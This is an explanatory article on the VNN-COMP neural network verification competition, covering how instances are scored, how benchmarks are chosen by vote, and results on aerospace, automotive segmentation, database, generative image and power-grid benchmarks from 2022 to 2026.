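# Industry-proposed and application-driven benchmarks in VNN-COMP

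## How VNN-COMP works and how its benchmarks are chosen

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, is a yearly contest between programs that prove or refute statements about what a neural network can output. It began in 2020, when practitioners had trouble choosing a program because there were so many and most were specialised. Since 2021 the organisers have run all the entries themselves on rented cloud computers of roughly equal cost. They present the ranking each summer at an event attached to the International Conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV).

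The ranking depends heavily on the test problems. At first, most of these came from two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Later editions added networks for aircraft maintenance, databases, power grids and other uses. A few of these networks came from companies and many from university groups. The significance of a good result on such a problem depends on what the programs have to prove, how they earn points, and who decides which problems count towards the score.

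### What a verifier decides

A verifier takes a trained network and a property. The property consists of a set of allowed inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, define the task as follows. For a network N, an input set φ and an output set ψ, the verifier must either prove that

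∀x: x ∈ φ ⇒ N(x) ∈ ψ

or produce a counterexample, meaning an x in φ for which N(x) lies outside ψ. The field took its vocabulary from logic solvers, which search for something that satisfies a description. Here the description is of a counterexample, so the words come out the opposite way from what a newcomer expects: "SAT" means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, and "UNSAT" means that the property holds. A verifier can also give up or run out of time.

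The most common property is local robustness. For example, a network might correctly label a CIFAR-10 photograph as a ship. The image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). The input set contains every image in which each number differs from the original by at most ε, often 1/255, which is one brightness step. The output set contains every list of scores in which "ship" has the highest score of the ten classes. Even if each number could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be 3^3072 images to test, a number with 1,466 digits. Testing can therefore find a counterexample, but it can't prove that none exists.

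Most of the leading verifiers prove a property by computing bounds on the network's outputs over the whole input set and splitting the problem when the bounds are too loose. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property is that the output stays below 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives a bound of 2 on the sum, which is too loose to prove the property. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, one of the units always outputs zero in each half, so the sum is at most 1 and the property holds. Real networks have thousands of these units, and each one that needs a split can double the number of cases, which is why time limits matter so much in this competition.

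The second example is a controller. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its benchmark contains 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Five inputs describe the situation of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. Brix, Müller and colleagues give this property: for every input in which the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the lowest of the five outputs must belong to neither "strong left" nor "strong right". (They read the lowest output as the worst option. In the competition's networks the lowest output is the advisory that the system issues, so there the same formula would forbid both strong turns. The mathematical form is the same either way.)

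The ACAS Xu condition differs from the ship example in two ways. Its input set is a whole region of flight situations rather than the neighbourhood of one recorded example. Its output condition is also more awkward, because the set of allowed outputs is not convex. The condition rules out two separate regions, one for each strong turn, whereas robustness requires nine inequalities to hold at once, which describes a convex set.

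ACAS Xu, the oldest application in the competition, has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, for 186 problems in total. In the original work on these properties, some took days and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, so the benchmark no longer separates the leading tools. The property holds in 139 problems and fails in 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, settled 92. It tries a standard attack (projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradient towards a counterexample) and then computes bounds without any splitting.

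### Files, time limits and points

Since 2021 every problem has come as two files. One contains the network in ONNX, a general format for exchanging neural networks, and the other contains the property in VNN-LIB, a format based on a language for logic solvers. The VNN-LIB file describes what would count as a counterexample. For the ship, it would give a lower and an upper limit for each of the 3,072 inputs and then a list of alternatives, such as the score for "cat" or the score for "dog" being at least as high as the score for "ship". Version 1.0 of the format covers many properties of this kind but cannot express linear arithmetic or relate two networks to each other. A proposer who needs either has to build it into the network as extra layers. Version 2.0, new in 2026, removes several of these limits.

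An *instance* consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances. The proposer sets the time limits, which under the rules can total at most six hours per benchmark, for example six instances of an hour or 100 of 3.6 minutes. The organisers do not seem to enforce this strictly, since the 2026 statistics list one benchmark at 15 hours and another at 11.5.

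In VNN-COMP 2026, tools earned 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and lost 150 for each wrong one. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers earned nothing. The organisers added up each tool's points within a benchmark and scaled them so that the best tool got 100. A tool's final score was the sum of its scaled scores over all benchmarks.

The scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, at most 100 points, however many instances it contains. Cersyve, which covers networks meant to certify that a controller is safe, has 12 instances. SafeNLP, which covers sentence classifiers for chatbots, has 1,080, almost a third of all instances in the main ranking. One cersyve instance is therefore worth 8.3 points of the final score, and one safeNLP instance 0.09. The verifier PyRAT, which came third overall, lost 8.3 points for missing one cersyve instance and 3.1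 for missing 33 on safeNLP.

The penalty for a wrong answer is deliberately severe. In 2026 the verifier NeuralSAT answered 963 of the safeNLP instances correctly, or 89%, but its 86 wrong answers brought its total to −3,270 points, which counts as zero. On a benchmark as small as cersyve, one wrong answer is enough to reduce the score to zero, because eleven correct answers earn only 110 points. A single error matters less on a large benchmark, but it can still change the ranking. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, solved 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, got the other one wrong, and finished fifth on that benchmark, behind a tool that had solved 181.

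A score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. On the 2026 traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by finding counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. In 2021 the organisers settled disputes by accepting the majority answer, or ignored instances on which the tools split. Since 2022 a tool that reports a violation has had to supply the counterexample, which the organisers check by running it through the network. In 2026 they tightened the check by requiring the input to satisfy the property file exactly. A counterexample whose output is right only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot be used to mark another tool wrong.

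This works well against false counterexamples but poorly against false proofs, because a verifier that wrongly reports a property as proved loses points only if a rival finds the counterexample. In 2023 the tool Marabou reported proofs for all 200 instances of ViT, a benchmark of small vision transformers, and received the full 100 points, while α,β-CROWN, with 79 proofs, received 39.5. The α,β-CROWN team discovered only after the competition that Marabou's method was unsound on these networks. In 2026 a different tool, ACT, also reported all 200 as proved, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may be right, but its score doesn't show that it is, because the proposers had removed nearly all images for which they could find a counterexample, and no tool produced one.

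The scoring rules have changed only modestly over the years. The 2021 and 2022 editions deducted 100 points for a wrong answer and gave a small bonus to the two fastest tools. In 2021, a violation that a simple attack could find was worth only 1 point. The 2023 edition dropped the bonus and raised the penalty to 150 points.

### From team proposals to a vote

Benchmarks are weighted equally, so adding a small one shifts as many points as adding one with a thousand instances. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters a great deal, and the rules for choosing them have changed several times.

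The first edition was a friendly competition with no winner. Eight teams ran their tools on their own machines. Three of the five benchmarks used MNIST, one used CIFAR-10, and the fifth, ACAS Xu, was the only practical application.

In 2021 only teams with a tool could propose benchmarks, one per team, and the participants agreed on the list in an online meeting on June 1. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, by Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), lists nine benchmarks, one of them unscored. Seven use image classifiers. The other two are ACAS Xu and NN4Sys, a set of networks for database indexing, which was the first new application.

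That changed in 2022. Each team could now submit or endorse up to two benchmarks, so someone without a verifier could propose one if a participating team used one of its two places to endorse it. The rule was meant to let in industry. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists proposals from two companies that entered no tool, Collins Aerospace and the carmaker Changan. Six of the 12 scored benchmarks are image classification. ACAS Xu is not on the scored list that year but returned the next.

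The 2023 edition had 10 scored benchmarks and 4 unscored ones, whose results did not affect the ranking. The published rules for that year contain no criterion for the split. Changan's benchmark from 2022 was among the unscored ones.

Since 2024, tool participants have voted on which benchmarks to score. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe two tracks in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool participants vote to score it. If it gets fewer votes, but at least one, it enters the extended track, which has its own ranking. A benchmark with no votes would not be scored, but every proposal received at least one vote in both 2024 and 2026.

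The extended track's 2026 ranking lists six tools, compared with thirteen in the regular track. Benchmarks can move from the extended track to the regular one. Five that were in the extended track in 2024 were in the regular track by 2026, including ViT, the traffic-sign benchmark and the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf.

### The 2026 calendar

Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, opened the season on February 21 and set out these dates:

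- April 2: kickoff meeting and discussion of the rules
- May 1: final rules
- May 8: deadline for new benchmarks
- May 29: vote on the benchmarks
- June 30: final tool scripts, after which the organisers start their runs
- July 24–25: results, in Lisbon

In practice things ran later. Ladner and colleagues report that proposals and discussion went on into June and that the tools arrived by mid-July.

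Anyone could register to propose a benchmark. On its website, VNN-COMP asks proposers for the ONNX networks, the VNN-LIB properties and a script that generates instances from a random seed. The script lets the organisers draw new instances for the final run, so teams can tune their tools to a benchmark but not to the exact instances in that run. Discussion takes place publicly on GitHub.

Only tool participants may vote on benchmarks. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools (the groups at Stony Brook and Vanderbilt entered two each), so if each team had one vote, six votes were enough to place a benchmark in the regular track. A company without a verifier can propose a benchmark but can't vote on its track, and the teams that do vote have their own tools scored on the benchmarks selected.

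### How much the mix has changed

The table counts scored benchmarks, plus all five from 2020, when there were no scores. A benchmark counts as image classification if its properties concern the class a network assigns to an image. The category excludes object detection, image segmentation, the malware classifier added in 2025, and benchmarks that exist to test verifiers.

| Year | Benchmarks | Image classifiers | Share |
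|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2021 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 2022 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 2023 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 2024 | 20 (12 regular, 8 extended) | 8 (5 regular, 3 extended) | 40% |
| 2025 | 25 (16 regular, 9 extended) | 8 (5 regular, 3 extended) | 32% |
| 2026 | 30 (24 regular, 6 extended) | 9 (all regular) | 30% |

Some of these numbers depend on judgement. The 2023 report labels only two benchmarks "image classification", but the count here also includes ViT, which classifies CIFAR-10 images and is labelled "vision", and a distribution-shift benchmark that attaches an image generator to an MNIST classifier. One row of the published 2022 list combines two closely related benchmarks and counts once. Two tables in the 2026 report divide the benchmarks into tracks differently. The 2026 figures here follow the report's statistics and detailed results. Its overview table still shows the 2025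 division of 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and the 2025 row here uses that list.

The share of benchmarks that are image classifiers has fallen from four fifths to under a third, even though their number has more than doubled, because other kinds were added faster. Not all of those other benchmarks are applications. At least four of the regular benchmarks in 2026 exist to test or compare verifiers, including SAT ReLU, which encodes random logic puzzles with known answers as networks. Conversely, the traffic-sign benchmark is an image classifier with an obvious practical use.

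## Benchmarks from companies: Collins Aerospace and Changan Automobile

Few companies have proposed benchmarks for VNN-COMP. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, and the Chinese carmaker Changan Automobile both did so in 2022, when the organisers first let teams endorse proposals from outsiders. Collins supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and Changan supplied networks that separate a car from the background of a photograph. The Collins benchmark still counts towards the main ranking in 2026, and seven tools now solve all of it. The best tool solved just over half of the Changan benchmark, which was no longer in the competition by 2024.

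### Predicting when an aircraft part will wear out

The remaining useful life of a part, such as a bearing, hydraulic pump or engine, is the time it has left in service. An airline that services its parts at fixed intervals will replace some that are still sound. With a reliable estimate of each part's remaining life, it could wait until the part needs work. In the benchmark's description, which Müller and colleagues reprint, Collins expects savings from longer gaps between inspections and better timing of jobs such as changing lubricant. Pilots could also see the estimate during a flight.

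The benchmark contains three convolutional networks, which pass small filters over sensor readings from a window of time to estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component. Brix and colleagues list them at 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. They have 5,500 to 28,000 neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Collins trained all three on the same recordings of the component degrading in flight.

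Collins says it wants to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together. Aviation authorities approve a safety-critical function only if its makers have used high-assurance methods to design and verify it. Collins argues that checking a network's correctness and robustness helps show that the network has no "unintended functionalities", meaning behaviour that nobody asked for.

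Later versions of the description cite three publications from 2023. One is *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a joint report by Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. The other two are papers by Dmitrii Kirov, Simone Fulvio Rollini and colleagues, one on formally verifying a neural network that predicts wear in aircraft equipment and one on the benchmark itself. The joint report with the regulator suggests serious interest in certification. Collins presents the networks as a realistic use case for future avionics, but doesn't claim they are part of a certified product.

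### Three kinds of requirement

Collins proposed three types of property. The description gives the size of the input changes but not the output limits, so the hours in the examples below are invented.

**Robustness.** Small errors in a few readings should not change the estimate much. Because the output is a number rather than a class, the property needs a tolerance τ. For a recorded input x⁰ and a chosen set S of its readings, it can take this form:

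∀x: (|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for i in S, and xᵢ = x⁰ᵢ for all other i) ⇒ |N(x) − N(x⁰)| ≤ τ

Collins puts between 2 and 16 readings in S and lets them change by 5% to 40%. For example, if a network estimates that a pump has 200 flight hours left, the property might let four pressure readings be wrong by 10% and require the estimate to stay between 180 and 220 hours. Sensors are noisy and drift, and an engineer would not want a slightly wrong reading to ground an aircraft or hide a failing pump.

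**Monotonicity** requires that the estimated life not go up when a reading that indicates wear, such as vibration, rises by 5% to 20% and nothing else changes. Robustness doesn't guarantee this. An estimate that rises from 200 to 210 hours as the vibration gets worse stays within the tolerance above, but a mechanic would have good reason to distrust it.

Collins's version is local, meaning it starts from one recorded input, so the verifier can compare the new estimate with a fixed number, N(x⁰). The general version would require, for any pair of inputs, that more wear never means more remaining life. Checking this involves two copies of the network, and version 1.0 of VNN-LIB has no way to relate them.

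An **if-then** property gives ranges for certain inputs and a range in which the estimate must then fall, without starting from a recorded input. For example, if temperature and vibration both stay within the band typical of a new bearing, the estimate must be above 500 hours. An engineer could write such a rule directly from knowledge of the part, and a proof would cover every situation in the band, including those absent from the test data. Properties with wider input ranges cover more situations but are generally harder to prove, and Collins supplies several versions with different widths.

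Most of the network's inputs stay fixed in these properties. Müller and colleagues report that between 2 and 200 can vary, depending on the instance. A robustness property changes at most 16 of at least 400 inputs, or at most 4%. Sixteen inputs could represent one faulty sensor over 16 time steps, but not noise in every sensor at once, which is probably more common in an aircraft.

### Results in 2022 and 2026

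| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 62 | 62 |
| Property holds | 16 | 45 |
| Property fails | 46 | 17 |
| Tools with listed results | 6 | 10 |
| Most instances solved by one tool | 61 | 62 |
| Tools that solved every instance | 0 | 7 |

In the benchmark's first year, 2022, the verifier nnenum from Stony Brook University solved 61 of the 62 instances in under four seconds each, without using a graphics processor. The time limits are generous, averaging almost six minutes in 2026. These networks have many times more neurons than the ACAS Xu networks, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The problems are probably easier because few inputs vary.

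On the remaining instance from 2022, the verifier α,β-CROWN reported a violation, while CGDTest, a tool that searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, reported that the property held. α,β-CROWN was right, but its competition version had not saved the counterexample to disk, and the team could only supply it after the scoring. The organisers deducted 100 points from α,β-CROWN, leaving it with 84.2 on this benchmark. With the file, it would have scored more than 99. CGDTest lost no points for its wrong answer on that instance, although it had 15 other wrong answers on the benchmark and ended with a negative total.

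By 2026 most of the tools entered for this benchmark could solve it. Ladner and colleagues list seven with a full score, including nnenum, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. The three others had very different problems:

- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved all 45 properties that hold but found none of the 17 counterexamples.
- SobolBox, which samples inputs and then searches around the most extreme outputs, found all 17 counterexamples but settled only one of the other 45 instances.
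- Agate, whose developer reported a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, had 17 wrong answers and no correct ones.

Three quarters of Collins's properties failed in 2022, but just over a quarter failed in 2026. Both reports describe the networks and properties in the same way, and neither explains the change. Collins's script picks test points with a random seed, so different test points may account for part of it. The change makes a tool's totals hard to compare across years. For example, a program that only looked for counterexamples could have solved 46 instances in 2022 but no more than 17 in 2026.

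The high failure rate in 2022 is also weak evidence that the networks are unsafe. Some robustness properties let readings change by 40%, and an engineer might accept a large change in the estimate when the readings are that far off. Before using such a network, the engineer would want to know which types of property failed and by how much, but the competition reports give only the total for all three types.

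### A second Collins benchmark with 1.2 million inputs

Another benchmark with the company's name has been in the extended track since at least 2024. Brix and colleagues list one network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, about 400 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image has. The network contains convolutional and fully connected layers, and operations that many verifiers handle less well than ReLU, such as squaring. The column for its application is blank because, according to both the 2024 and 2026 reports, the organisers had not yet obtained a description. In 2026 the same was true of every other benchmark in the extended track.

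The network may well process camera images, since its input size matches a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, which consists of 1,228,800 numbers. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, and the properties would remain unexplained even if it were right.

The benchmark has six instances, which share a time budget of six hours. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools found counterexamples for all six in 2026. This result is useful because it shows that the tools can load a network of this size, search its input space and return a counterexample that passes the organisers' check. It isn't evidence that they could prove a property of the network, because a gradient-based search can often find a counterexample on networks far too large for a proof. None of the six instances has a true property, so the benchmark never tests whether a tool can prove one.

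Without a description, an outsider also can't tell what the six failures mean. They could be serious faults in a system that Collins cares about, or the proposers could have chosen input changes so large that any network would fail.

### Changan's car outlines

Changan engineers Yonggang Luo and Jinyan Ma proposed a segmentation benchmark called Carvana UNet. They pointed out that most verification benchmarks concerned image classification, whereas a self-driving car depends more on object detection and segmentation. A segmentation network labels every pixel, in this case as "car" or "background". The benchmark is named after the Carvana dataset of 5,088 car pictures and U-Net, a standard segmentation architecture that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again.

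Luo and Ma simplified the architecture heavily. The first of their two networks has four convolutional layers, each followed by normalisation and ReLU units, and does not resize the image. The second adds one layer that shrinks the image and one that enlarges it. The images are only 31 by 47 pixels (1,457 in total), but the networks have 275,000 to 373,000 neurons, roughly 10 to 13 times as many as the largest Collins network for remaining life.

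A segmentation network normally has an output for every pixel, which makes the property awkward to write down. Changan wanted more than 1,314 pixels, about 90%, to stay correct when each colour value changes slightly, so a counterexample is any image with at least 143 wrong pixels. With separate pixel outputs, the property file would have to list every possible set of 143 pixels, and the number of such sets has about 200 digits.

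Changan avoided this by moving the counting into the network. Besides the three colour channels, the input has a fourth channel that contains a reference mask, showing which pixels belong to the car. Extra operations at the end of the network compare its answer with the mask and output a single number, the count of correct pixels. The whole property then reduces to one inequality:

∀x: ‖x − x⁰‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ N(x) > 1314

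Here x stands for the colour values, ε is 1/255 or 3/255, and the mask stays fixed. Under the formula, each colour value can change by at most one or three brightness steps, respectively.

The single number discards information that matters for driving. 143 errors scattered along the edge of a car count the same as 143 errors in one block, which could be a missing wheel. The reference mask also comes from a model rather than from a person's outline of the car, so a proof shows that the network's output keeps agreeing with a mask that could itself be wrong.

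Changan selected pictures on which the networks already labelled about 99% of the pixels correctly, leaving roughly 15 errors before any change. A counterexample would have to raise that number to 143. The properties were therefore likely to be true, and the hard part was proving them.

Only three of the eleven tools in the 2022 competition solved any of the 72 instances within the limit of five minutes each. α,β-CROWN proved 39, MN-BaB from ETH Zurich proved 19, and VeriNet from Imperial College London proved 3, which took it more than four minutes each. All three tools ran on graphics processors. No tool found a counterexample, so the competition left the other 33 instances undecided.

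This benchmark left far more room for improvement than the other 2022 proposal, because 46% of its instances were still unsolved. Even so, the organisers ran it unscored in 2023, and it is missing from the lists for 2024 and 2026. None of the reports gives a reason. Possibly most teams had nothing to gain from it, since eight of the eleven had scored no points on it and supporting its architecture would have taken work.

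The 2026 regular track still goes beyond classification. It includes an object-detection benchmark, Yolo, in which a tool has to prove that at least one predicted box still identifies the right object when the image changes slightly. Its proposers also had to shrink a standard network to make the problem manageable, but they belong to the α,β-CROWN team, which enters its own verifier.

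## Benchmarks from applied research: databases, generated images and power grids

University groups have supplied most of the application benchmarks in VNN-COMP, sometimes together with a government laboratory. Three of these benchmarks are NN4Sys, with networks used inside databases and video players; cGAN, with networks that generate camera images; and ML4ACOPF, with networks that predict power grid settings.

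None of these uses fitted the competition's format at first, so the proposers had to replace several networks with one, join two networks end to end, or attach physical equations to a network's output. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all or nearly all of each benchmark, but its proofs apply to the adapted networks.

### NN4Sys: predicting where to find a record

A database uses an index, usually a search tree, to find a record without reading the whole table. In 2018 Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed a *learned index*, in which neural networks estimate a record's position from its key, such as a customer number. The database then searches around that position. A bad estimate makes the search longer, or causes the database to miss the record if it only searches within a fixed distance.

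The α,β-CROWN team and researchers at Northeastern University propose NN4Sys, which has been in the competition since 2021. According to their description, reprinted by Ladner and colleagues, a network's output "can be arbitrary" and may cause unexpected problems in the system around it. The property for the learned index therefore limits the prediction error.

Here is an invented example. A table lists customers in order of their numbers. Numbers 4,200 to 4,260 occupy positions 310 to 318, and the database can tolerate an error of 20 positions. The property then pairs an input interval with an output interval:

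4200 ≤ x ≤ 4260 ⇒ 298 ≤ N(x) ≤ 330

Any estimate from 298 to 330 is at most 20 positions off for every record in the range, because 298 is 20 too low for the record at position 318 and 330 is 20 too high for the record at position 310.

The output interval narrows as the distance between the first and last record grows. If the input interval covered more than 40 positions, no estimate could be within 20 of both ends, and the output interval would be empty. Each pair of intervals can therefore cover only a short range of keys, and a property in NN4Sys is a collection of such pairs. A counterexample is a key from any of the input intervals whose estimate falls outside the matching output interval.

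The stored keys form a finite list, so an engineer could test the network on all of them. A proof also covers the numbers in between, which matters when someone looks up a customer number that doesn't exist, such as 4,217. The database can safely answer "not found" only if it has searched the place where that record would be.

#### One large network instead of a tree

A learned index normally consists of a tree of small networks. The root network's rough estimate determines which network in the next stage makes the final one. The proposers call this choice a "switch" and describe it as inconvenient or unsupported for verification. Most verifiers compute bounds on the assumption that every input passes through the same layers. With a switch, two neighbouring keys can go to different networks, so a verifier would have to find every network that an input interval can reach and check each one.

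The proposers avoided the problem by training one larger network to do the whole job. In their earlier description, however, which Brix and colleagues reprinted in 2023, the proposers wrote that they had merged the small networks into a larger one. The difference would matter to a database engineer because a merged network could reproduce the tree's estimates exactly. A newly trained network makes its own errors, and a proof about it does not apply to the tree.

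#### Query sizes and video quality

Only two of the eleven networks in the 2026 benchmark are learned indexes. Four others do *cardinality estimation*, which means predicting how many rows a query will match to help the database choose an efficient way to run it. The remaining five do *adaptive bitrate* selection, which means choosing the quality of a video stream as conditions change. These nine have a more complicated internal structure than the index networks. The proposers describe this structure in their NN4SysBench paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The eleven networks have 33,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs that can vary.

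For both of these uses, NN4Sys includes monotonicity as well as error limits. A larger input must not lead to a smaller output:

x ≤ x′ ⇒ N(x) ≤ N(x′)

For example, a search for orders between €10 and €50 matches at least as many rows as one for orders between €10 and €20, so its estimate should be at least as high. For video, a sensible rule would be that a faster connection never leads to lower quality.

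These properties let both inputs vary, unlike the monotonicity properties from Collins Aerospace. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, a proposer therefore has to put both runs of the network into one file, for example with the difference between the two estimates as the output.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months by having the AI model Claude write the code, proved 184. PyRAT proved 163, NeuralSAT 121 and nnenum 22. No tool found a valid counterexample, so any false proof would have gone undetected.

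### cGAN: drawing a car at a requested distance

Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook proposed cGAN in 2023 to cover networks that generate images, whereas most image benchmarks concern networks that interpret them. The name stands for *conditional generative adversarial network*, in which a generator learns to produce images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. "Conditional" means that the generator also receives an instruction.

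Here the generator receives a distance as its instruction, along with four numbers that control the surroundings. It has to draw the view from a car's camera with another vehicle that far ahead. A developer could use such images to test a driving system in situations that nobody has photographed, but the tests would be misleading if the vehicle were at the wrong distance.

It is very hard to write "this picture shows a car 20 metres away" as a condition on pixels. The proposers used the discriminator to measure the distance instead. Besides a score for how real the image looks, it outputs an estimate of how far away the vehicle is. If G is the generator, D the discriminator's distance estimate, d the requested distance and z the four other numbers, the property has this form:

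|d − d₀| ≤ δ and z in a small box ⇒ |D(G(d, z)) − d₀| ≤ δ′

The output tolerance δ′ is slightly larger than the input tolerance δ. For example, if the request is between 19.5 and 20.5 metres, the estimate might have to be between 19 and 21 metres (these numbers are invented).

#### Why five inputs are enough

The verifier receives the generator and discriminator as one network, so the image is an intermediate result and the only inputs are the distance and the four other numbers. The images measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, so each has at least 1,024 values.

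This makes the problem much easier to split. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller boxes, while halving the ranges of 1,024 pixel values would produce 2^1024. A verifier can therefore split the input set directly, even though the largest of these networks has 68 million parameters, some 5,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The input set is also more meaningful than in most image benchmarks, because it contains only images the generator can produce, with no arbitrary pixel noise.

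#### When the discriminator is wrong

The weakness of this approach is that the discriminator may misjudge the distance. Suppose the generator receives a request for a car at 20 metres and draws one at 30. If the discriminator estimates 20, the property holds although the picture is wrong. A counterexample can also result from the discriminator misjudging a correct picture.

The two networks were trained together, so they may well make the same mistakes. For example, both might estimate distance mainly from the vehicle's size in the picture and mistake a large van for a nearby car. A proof of the property would not reveal this, so a developer would need an independent measurement of distance, such as one based on the camera's geometry. The property also does not use the discriminator's realism score, so a picture that looks nothing like a street could satisfy it.

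In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 instances, proving 8 properties and finding counterexamples to 12, and PyRAT solved 19. In more than half of the instances, therefore, the discriminator's estimate can differ from the requested distance by more than the tolerance, even within a small input range.

SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. However, it relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "property holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. It also gave two wrong answers, which brought its total to −110 points.

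### ML4ACOPF: predicting settings for a power grid

A power grid's operator must repeatedly decide how much each generator should produce, and at what voltage, to meet demand cheaply without overloading the equipment. This problem is called *AC optimal power flow* (ACOPF). The equations for alternating current are nonlinear and slow to solve on a large grid, whereas a trained neural network can give an approximate answer almost at once. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed a benchmark for checking whether these answers stay within the grid's limits.

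The inputs describe demand. For each load there is a value for active power, which does useful work, and one for reactive power, which flows back and forth and affects the voltage. The networks have 22 to 402 inputs, which at two numbers per load means 11 to 201 loads. The properties cover four types of constraint:

- **Power balance:** at each bus, a point where lines, generators and customers connect, the net power must equal the total flow into the connected lines.
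- **Thermal limits:** the flow on each line must stay within its limits, since too much current overheats the line.
- **Generation limits:** each generator's active and reactive output must stay within its range.
- **Voltage limits:** the voltage at each bus must be neither too high nor too low.

A network's approximate answer will almost never satisfy the power balance exactly. The properties therefore allow a small violation. If a bus has 100 megawatts to send out and its lines carry away 97, for example, the violation is 3 megawatts, which would pass with a tolerance of 5. (These numbers are invented.)

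#### Equations inside the network

The network predicts settings, but the first two constraints concern power flows, which someone has to calculate from those settings. In a simplified textbook form, which ignores details such as the line's capacitance, the active power flowing from bus i into a line to bus j is

Pᵢⱼ = g·Vᵢ² − Vᵢ·Vⱼ·(g·cos θ + b·sin θ)

Here Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the voltages at the two ends, θ is the difference between their phase angles, and g and b are constants of the line. VNN-LIB did not support sine or cosine when the researchers designed the benchmark, so they could not write a limit on Pᵢⱼ in the property file.

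They put the calculation into the network file instead. The part that predicts the settings uses only matrix multiplications and ReLU units. Its predictions go into a second part, which uses squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids to calculate how badly the settings violate each constraint. If v is the violation and τ the tolerance, the property file only has to state that

v(x, N(x)) ≤ τ for every demand x near x⁰

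This is simple to write but harder to prove, because a sine is curved. Splitting a ReLU unit at zero leaves two straight pieces, but however often the verifier splits a sine's range, it still has to enclose each piece between straight lines and allow for the gap. In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team extended its splitting method to general nonlinear functions and named ML4ACOPF as an example it could now handle. Brix and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as the only tool with a score on the benchmark that year.

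#### Setting the difficulty with an attack

Each property starts from a demand pattern for which the grid problem has a known valid solution. The proposers let the demand vary around this pattern and searched for counterexamples with a simple version of projected gradient descent (PGD). They adjusted how far the demand could vary and how large a violation to tolerate until the search no longer found any.

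Setting the tolerance this way is sensible for a competition, because a tool can't score points with a quick attack. It is less convincing as a safety requirement, because the tolerance depends partly on what one attack failed to find, whereas a grid operator would derive it from what the lines and generators can withstand. The proposers also acknowledge that their changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

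The 2026 results fit this design. SuperSimple, which begins with a PGD attack, found no counterexamples and proved 17 of the 69 instances. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six counterexamples, so the proposers' attack had missed some real failures. α,β-CROWN also proved 62 instances, which brought its total to 68 solved. Vibecheck solved 66, NeuralSAT 48, PyRAT 40 and Vanderbilt University's NNV 19. The time limit averaged ten minutes per instance.

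### How the results changed from 2023 to 2026

The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how many instances three tools with long records solved.

| Benchmark | Tool | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | α,β-CROWN | 194 | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| NN4Sys | PyRAT | 40 | 53 | 40 | 163 |
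| NN4Sys | nnenum | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| cGAN | α,β-CROWN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| cGAN | PyRAT | 19 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| cGAN | nnenum | 17 | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| ML4ACOPF | α,β-CROWN | 19 | 62 | 63 | 68 |
| ML4ACOPF | PyRAT | – | 32 | 39 | 40 |

α,β-CROWN has had no room to improve on NN4Sys since 2023. Its team helps propose the benchmark, which may have given it an early advantage, but other tools have since come much closer to its results. PyRAT quadrupled its total between 2025 and 2026. Part of that gain may come from its move in 2026 to a machine with a graphics processor, which is better suited to this kind of work.

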